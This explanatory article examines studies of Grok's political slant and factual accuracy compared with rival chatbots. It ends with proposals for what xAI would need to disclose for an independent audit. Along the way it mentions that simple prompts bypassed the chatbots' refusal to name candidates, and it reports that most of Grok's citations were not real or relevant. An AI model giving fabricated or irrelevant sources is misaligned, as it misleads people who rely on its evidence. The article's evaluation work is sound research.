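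The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's own, and suggests that somebody intervened on that topic. This is possible, but Grok gave about nine other exclusively right-leaning answers, and at least a few of those would probably match Musk's views without any intervention.

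The 30-word limit also affected the results. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* describes a replication with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which relaxed the Post's conditions one after another:

| Condition | GPT-5.5, left-only answers | Claude Opus 4.8, left-only answers |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post result | 80% | 43% |
| Word limit removed | 62% | 17% |
| All style instructions removed | 34% | 9% |
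| Fringe questions also removed | 16% | 0% |

The last step removed questions to which few Republicans would give the supposedly right-wing answer, such as whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. This correction is sensible, but it changes what the test covers. The replication didn't include Grok, whose left-only and right-only shares might both shrink with longer answers, since these leave room for both sides.

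### Choosing a candidate with and without web search

In October 2026, a test by the research and design studio Convovo seemed to show the opposite lean in Grok. Its leader, Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 American elections. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races*.

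These high figures measure how consistently a model picks one side, not how strongly it favours that side. A model that found the Republican slightly better every time would score 100%. The consumer versions of both chatbots also refused to answer the same direct question. Parikh said that simple prompts bypassed the refusal, while OpenAI objected that the API doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

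A field study largely supports OpenAI on this point. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), published on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, reports on 160 people who asked ChatGPT election questions through their own accounts. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting. Nobody seems to have run a similar study on Grok.

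Parikh's data on web searches help explain the choices. Grok's answers cited X 41% of the time, a Christian conservative voter guide 39%, and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action 23%. GPT relied more on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Grok searched more for immigration, taxes and crime, while GPT searched more for healthcare and abortion. In Grok's favour, it was more likely to look up both candidates, and more likely to pick the Democrat when the Republican faced a serious scandal.

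At the request of the news site TechCrunch, Parikh repeated 30 races with web search turned off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT chose 24 Democrats and one Republican and declined five times. Grok chose three Democrats and declined 27 times. Parikh concluded that GPT's preference is in its weights, while Grok's depends on its search terms and sources.

The conclusion about GPT looks sound, but the one about Grok goes further than the data allow. Grok made only three choices without search, so the test shows that it stopped choosing, not that it had no preference. Its weights could well be what leads it to search for crime and not healthcare, though hidden instructions are another possibility. UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

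A better test would save the pages each model found and give both sets to both models. If Grok still chose Republicans after reading GPT's pages, the sources couldn't be the main cause. If GPT started choosing Republicans after reading Grok's pages, the sources probably would be the main cause.

The effect of search can also change direction between countries. Miyazaki and Hall asked two versions of Grok 4.1 Fast to recommend parties for invented Japanese voters. One version searched only the web, and the other also searched X. Stanford APARC reports that adding X made the recommendations lean further left, although political debate on X in the United States might suggest the opposite.

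### Why the slant tests disagree

Other tests produced different results. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study of models released by late summer 2025, in which Americans rated Grok's answers to contentious political questions the most left-wing. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports that Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test of paired requests, compared with 95% for two Anthropic models and 89% for GPT-5. Vetto, an evaluation company, had an AI simulate users in conversations of 26 to 30 messages and ranked Grok 4.3 the most neutral of five models.

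| Test | Grok version | Task | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans' ratings | 2025 model | Answer contentious questions | Most left-wing |
| New York Times | Mid-2025, successive prompts | Answer survey questions | More answers moved right than left |
| Anthropic | Grok 4 | Help both sides equally | 96% even-handed |
| Washington Post | Grok 4.3 | Answer in 30 words | Mixed |
| Vetto | Grok 4.3 | Stay neutral in a long conversation | Passed 72% of the time, ranked first |
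| Convovo | Grok 4.7 | Name one candidate, with search | 92% Republican |

These results can all be correct, since the versions and tasks differ. A chatbot could help both sides equally well with their essays and still choose one party's candidates when forced to. Grok may also have moved to the right between 2025 and late 2026, but the table can't show that, because no two rows use the same questions on different versions.

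The favourable results are the strongest part of the company's case, and one comes from a competitor. Small differences between top scores don't mean much, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that the grading models may apply the same standard differently, with Claude stricter about whether both sides get equally good arguments. Vetto's test had only 54 scenarios. If each counts as one observation, Grok's 15-point lead over Claude Opus 4.8 is about 1.6 standard errors, while its 38-point lead over GPT-5.5 is far larger than chance would explain.

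None of this establishes whether Grok is truthful, since these tests measured slant and not accuracy.

### The Just Facts test of accuracy

In August 2026, Just Facts, a research group with conservative and libertarian leanings, published a test of political falsehoods. Its president, James Agresti, describes the test in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). The group gave the paid versions of four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, each targeting a falsehood that suits either the left or the right. One asks whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country, as Trump has falsely claimed.

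The test had some good features. Just Facts wrote its analysis plan in advance, used new accounts so that the chatbots couldn't adapt to a known user, and published the questions and answers.

The published percentages and the total of 74 wrong answers fit only one split of the questions, with 33 on falsehoods that suit the right and 67 on falsehoods that suit the left. The number of correct answers follows from that:

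| Chatbot | Falsehoods that suit the right (33) | Falsehoods that suit the left (67) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 24 (73%) | 56 (84%) | 80 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 31 (94%) | 50 (75%) | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 (91%) | 51 (76%) | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 (91%) | 54 (81%) | 84 |

Grok's 11-point gap in accuracy between the two sides could easily be due to chance. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts like these, gives a *p*-value of about 0.29, so a gap at least this large would occur about 29% of the time if Grok were equally accurate on both sides. Agresti acknowledges that only ChatGPT's gap is statistically significant. His conclusion that Grok is "rightwardly misinformed" is therefore too strong if it rests on Grok's own gap.

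A comparison between chatbots is more informative. The other three all did better on the questions about right-wing falsehoods, so those questions may be easier. If they are, Grok should have done better on them too, but it scored 11 points lower on them, while ChatGPT scored 19 points higher. The 30-point difference between these gaps is about 2.7 standard errors, treating the answers as independent. The same comparison gives 2.2 standard errors with Gemini and 1.9 with Claude. This is some evidence that Grok's errors lean further to the right than those of its rivals, especially ChatGPT's, even though Grok's own gap is inconclusive.

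The balance of questions also affects the ranking. Two-thirds of the questions target left-wing falsehoods, on which Grok did best of the four. If the two sides were weighted equally, Grok would score about 78% and the others between 84% and 86%. That gap is small enough to be due to chance, but chance could also explain any apparent tie in the total scores.

Some of the answer key is open to dispute. Rzeczpospolita reports that all four chatbots said the American violent crime rate in 2023 was near a 50-year low. Just Facts counted this as a left-wing falsehood because Justice Department figures show a 37% rise between 2020 and 2023. But a rate can rise for three years from a very low point and still be near a 50-year low. This item doesn't affect the comparison between chatbots, since all four gave the same answer, but it makes them all look slightly more prone to left-wing falsehoods.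 Grok seems to have made a clearer mistake on another item, where it answered that every illegal immigrant has committed a crime merely by being in the country. Overstaying a visa, for example, is usually a civil violation.

Many of the questions also come from material Just Facts has published online, and Grok listed Just Facts as a source in its first response. Grok may therefore have taken some of its correct answers from that material. Because every question targets a falsehood, the test also doesn't separate knowledge from response bias.

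Grok did worst on sources. Just Facts judged 32% of its citations real and relevant, compared with 57% for ChatGPT, 49% for Gemini and 44% for Claude. If each chatbot supplied about 100 citations, the gap between Grok and ChatGPT is much larger than chance would likely produce. Poor sourcing looks like a bigger problem for a company that promises evidence-based answers than an 11-point gap between the camps.

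### Other tests of accuracy

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, tested chatbots on practical information about voting. It found that 66% of Grok 4.3's answers were accurate, specific and complete, compared with 89% for GPT-5.5, 84% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An answer could fail just for omitting a deadline, so the failure rates overstate how often the chatbots gave false information.

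Grok came last in a test by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports factual errors in nearly 52% of Grok's answers about elections, compared with nearly 36% for all four chatbots together. Grok's biased answers mostly leaned right, while the others' leaned left. The test doesn't establish that leaning right made Grok less accurate, because Claude, which leaned left, had a similar overall score. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives overall accuracy as 57.1% for Grok, 58.9% for Claude and 91.1% for ChatGPT, which also leaned left. Differences in search tools or general quality could explain all of these gaps in accuracy.

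Outside politics, Grok looks ordinary in how well it resists falsehoods. RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie* describes a test in which chatbots answered more than 40,000 questions about films and novels, and some of the questions nudged them to accept a falsehood. Claude resisted best, Grok and ChatGPT resisted moderately well, and Gemini and DeepSeek accepted the falsehood nearly half the time.

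Grok has also done well on tests of general capability despite political steering. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, in the same week as the "MechaHitler" posts, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it first on its index of model intelligence. The steering may still have made the model less capable than it would otherwise have been, but nobody outside xAI can check, because they can't test the same model without the steering.

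The accuracy tests don't support the claim that Grok is the most truthful chatbot. They also don't show that ideology made it less accurate.

### Why outsiders can't isolate the effect of training

Every test above compares Grok with other companies' products, which differ from it in training data, size, search tools and instructions. The only useful exception is the New York Times test, which changed the prompts and tried to hold the model fixed. No published test holds the prompt and search results fixed and changes only the political content of Grok's training.

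The product can also change before an audit is finished. The Princeton researchers repeated their ChatGPT study about a week after the November 2026 election, with 167 users in the same five states. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026) reports that the chatbot named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, up from 2 of 576. Before the election, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a provider of official voting information, but none did afterwards. The questions were now in the past tense and the election was over, so these changes could have happened without OpenAI retraining the model. A researcher who tested one version before the election and another after it could easily have attributed the difference to training.

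Memory also makes answers differ between users. In the first study, turning it on moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. The effect is small, but two people can get slightly different political answers from the same model on the same day. Auditors can avoid this by using a new account, but they would then be testing a version of the chatbot that few regular users see.

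An invented example shows what an auditor would need to see. The figures are the percentages of false claims that a chatbot accepts on a balanced test:

| Version tested | Suits the right | Suits the left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model alone | 18% | 22% | −4 |
| Trained model alone | 22% | 20% | +2 |
| Trained model with its system prompt | 30% | 17% | +13 |
| Same, with live search | 25% | 12% | +13 |

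Training moved the difference by 6 points and the system prompt moved it by 11, but an outsider sees only the last row and might blame the whole 13-point lean on training. Search reduced errors on both sides and left the lean unchanged. These effects may depend on each other, so a thorough audit would also test search without the prompt.

### What xAI would have to disclose

xAI already publishes some of what an auditor needs. Its promise to release system prompts went further than many companies' practice at the time, and it has released the weights of some older models, including the base model of Grok-1. But published prompts are only useful for an audit if they are complete, and the hidden tokens in Convovo's test leave that in doubt. To settle whether Grok's political training has made it more or less truthful, the company would need to provide:

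- a dated record of every instruction the model receives, in the app, on X and through the API
- access to saved copies of the model from before and after each stage of training that might affect its politics
- a description of that training, with samples of the data and the rules for editing or rejecting text
- a way to turn search off or replay a fixed set of search results
- the individual answers and confidence levels from a balanced test of factual claims.

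xAI wouldn't have to publish its most valuable weights. Independent testers could send questions to the saved copies on the company's own computers, provided they chose the questions and could verify which copy answered. The American government's procurement rules ask for truth-seeking models, but a contractor can meet them with much less evidence than this.

Saved copies would help little if xAI steered Grok in pretraining by using a rewritten corpus, because there may be no earlier copy that learned from the original text. The company could train two small models in the same way, one on a sample of the original text and one on Grok's rewrite of the same sample. If the second model accepted fewer false claims from both camps, that would support Musk's plan. If it rejected more of the left's false claims but accepted more of the right's, the rewriting would have introduced a bias. Small models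 may not behave exactly like large ones, but this comparison would test the plan itself, which no audit of the finished chatbot can do.
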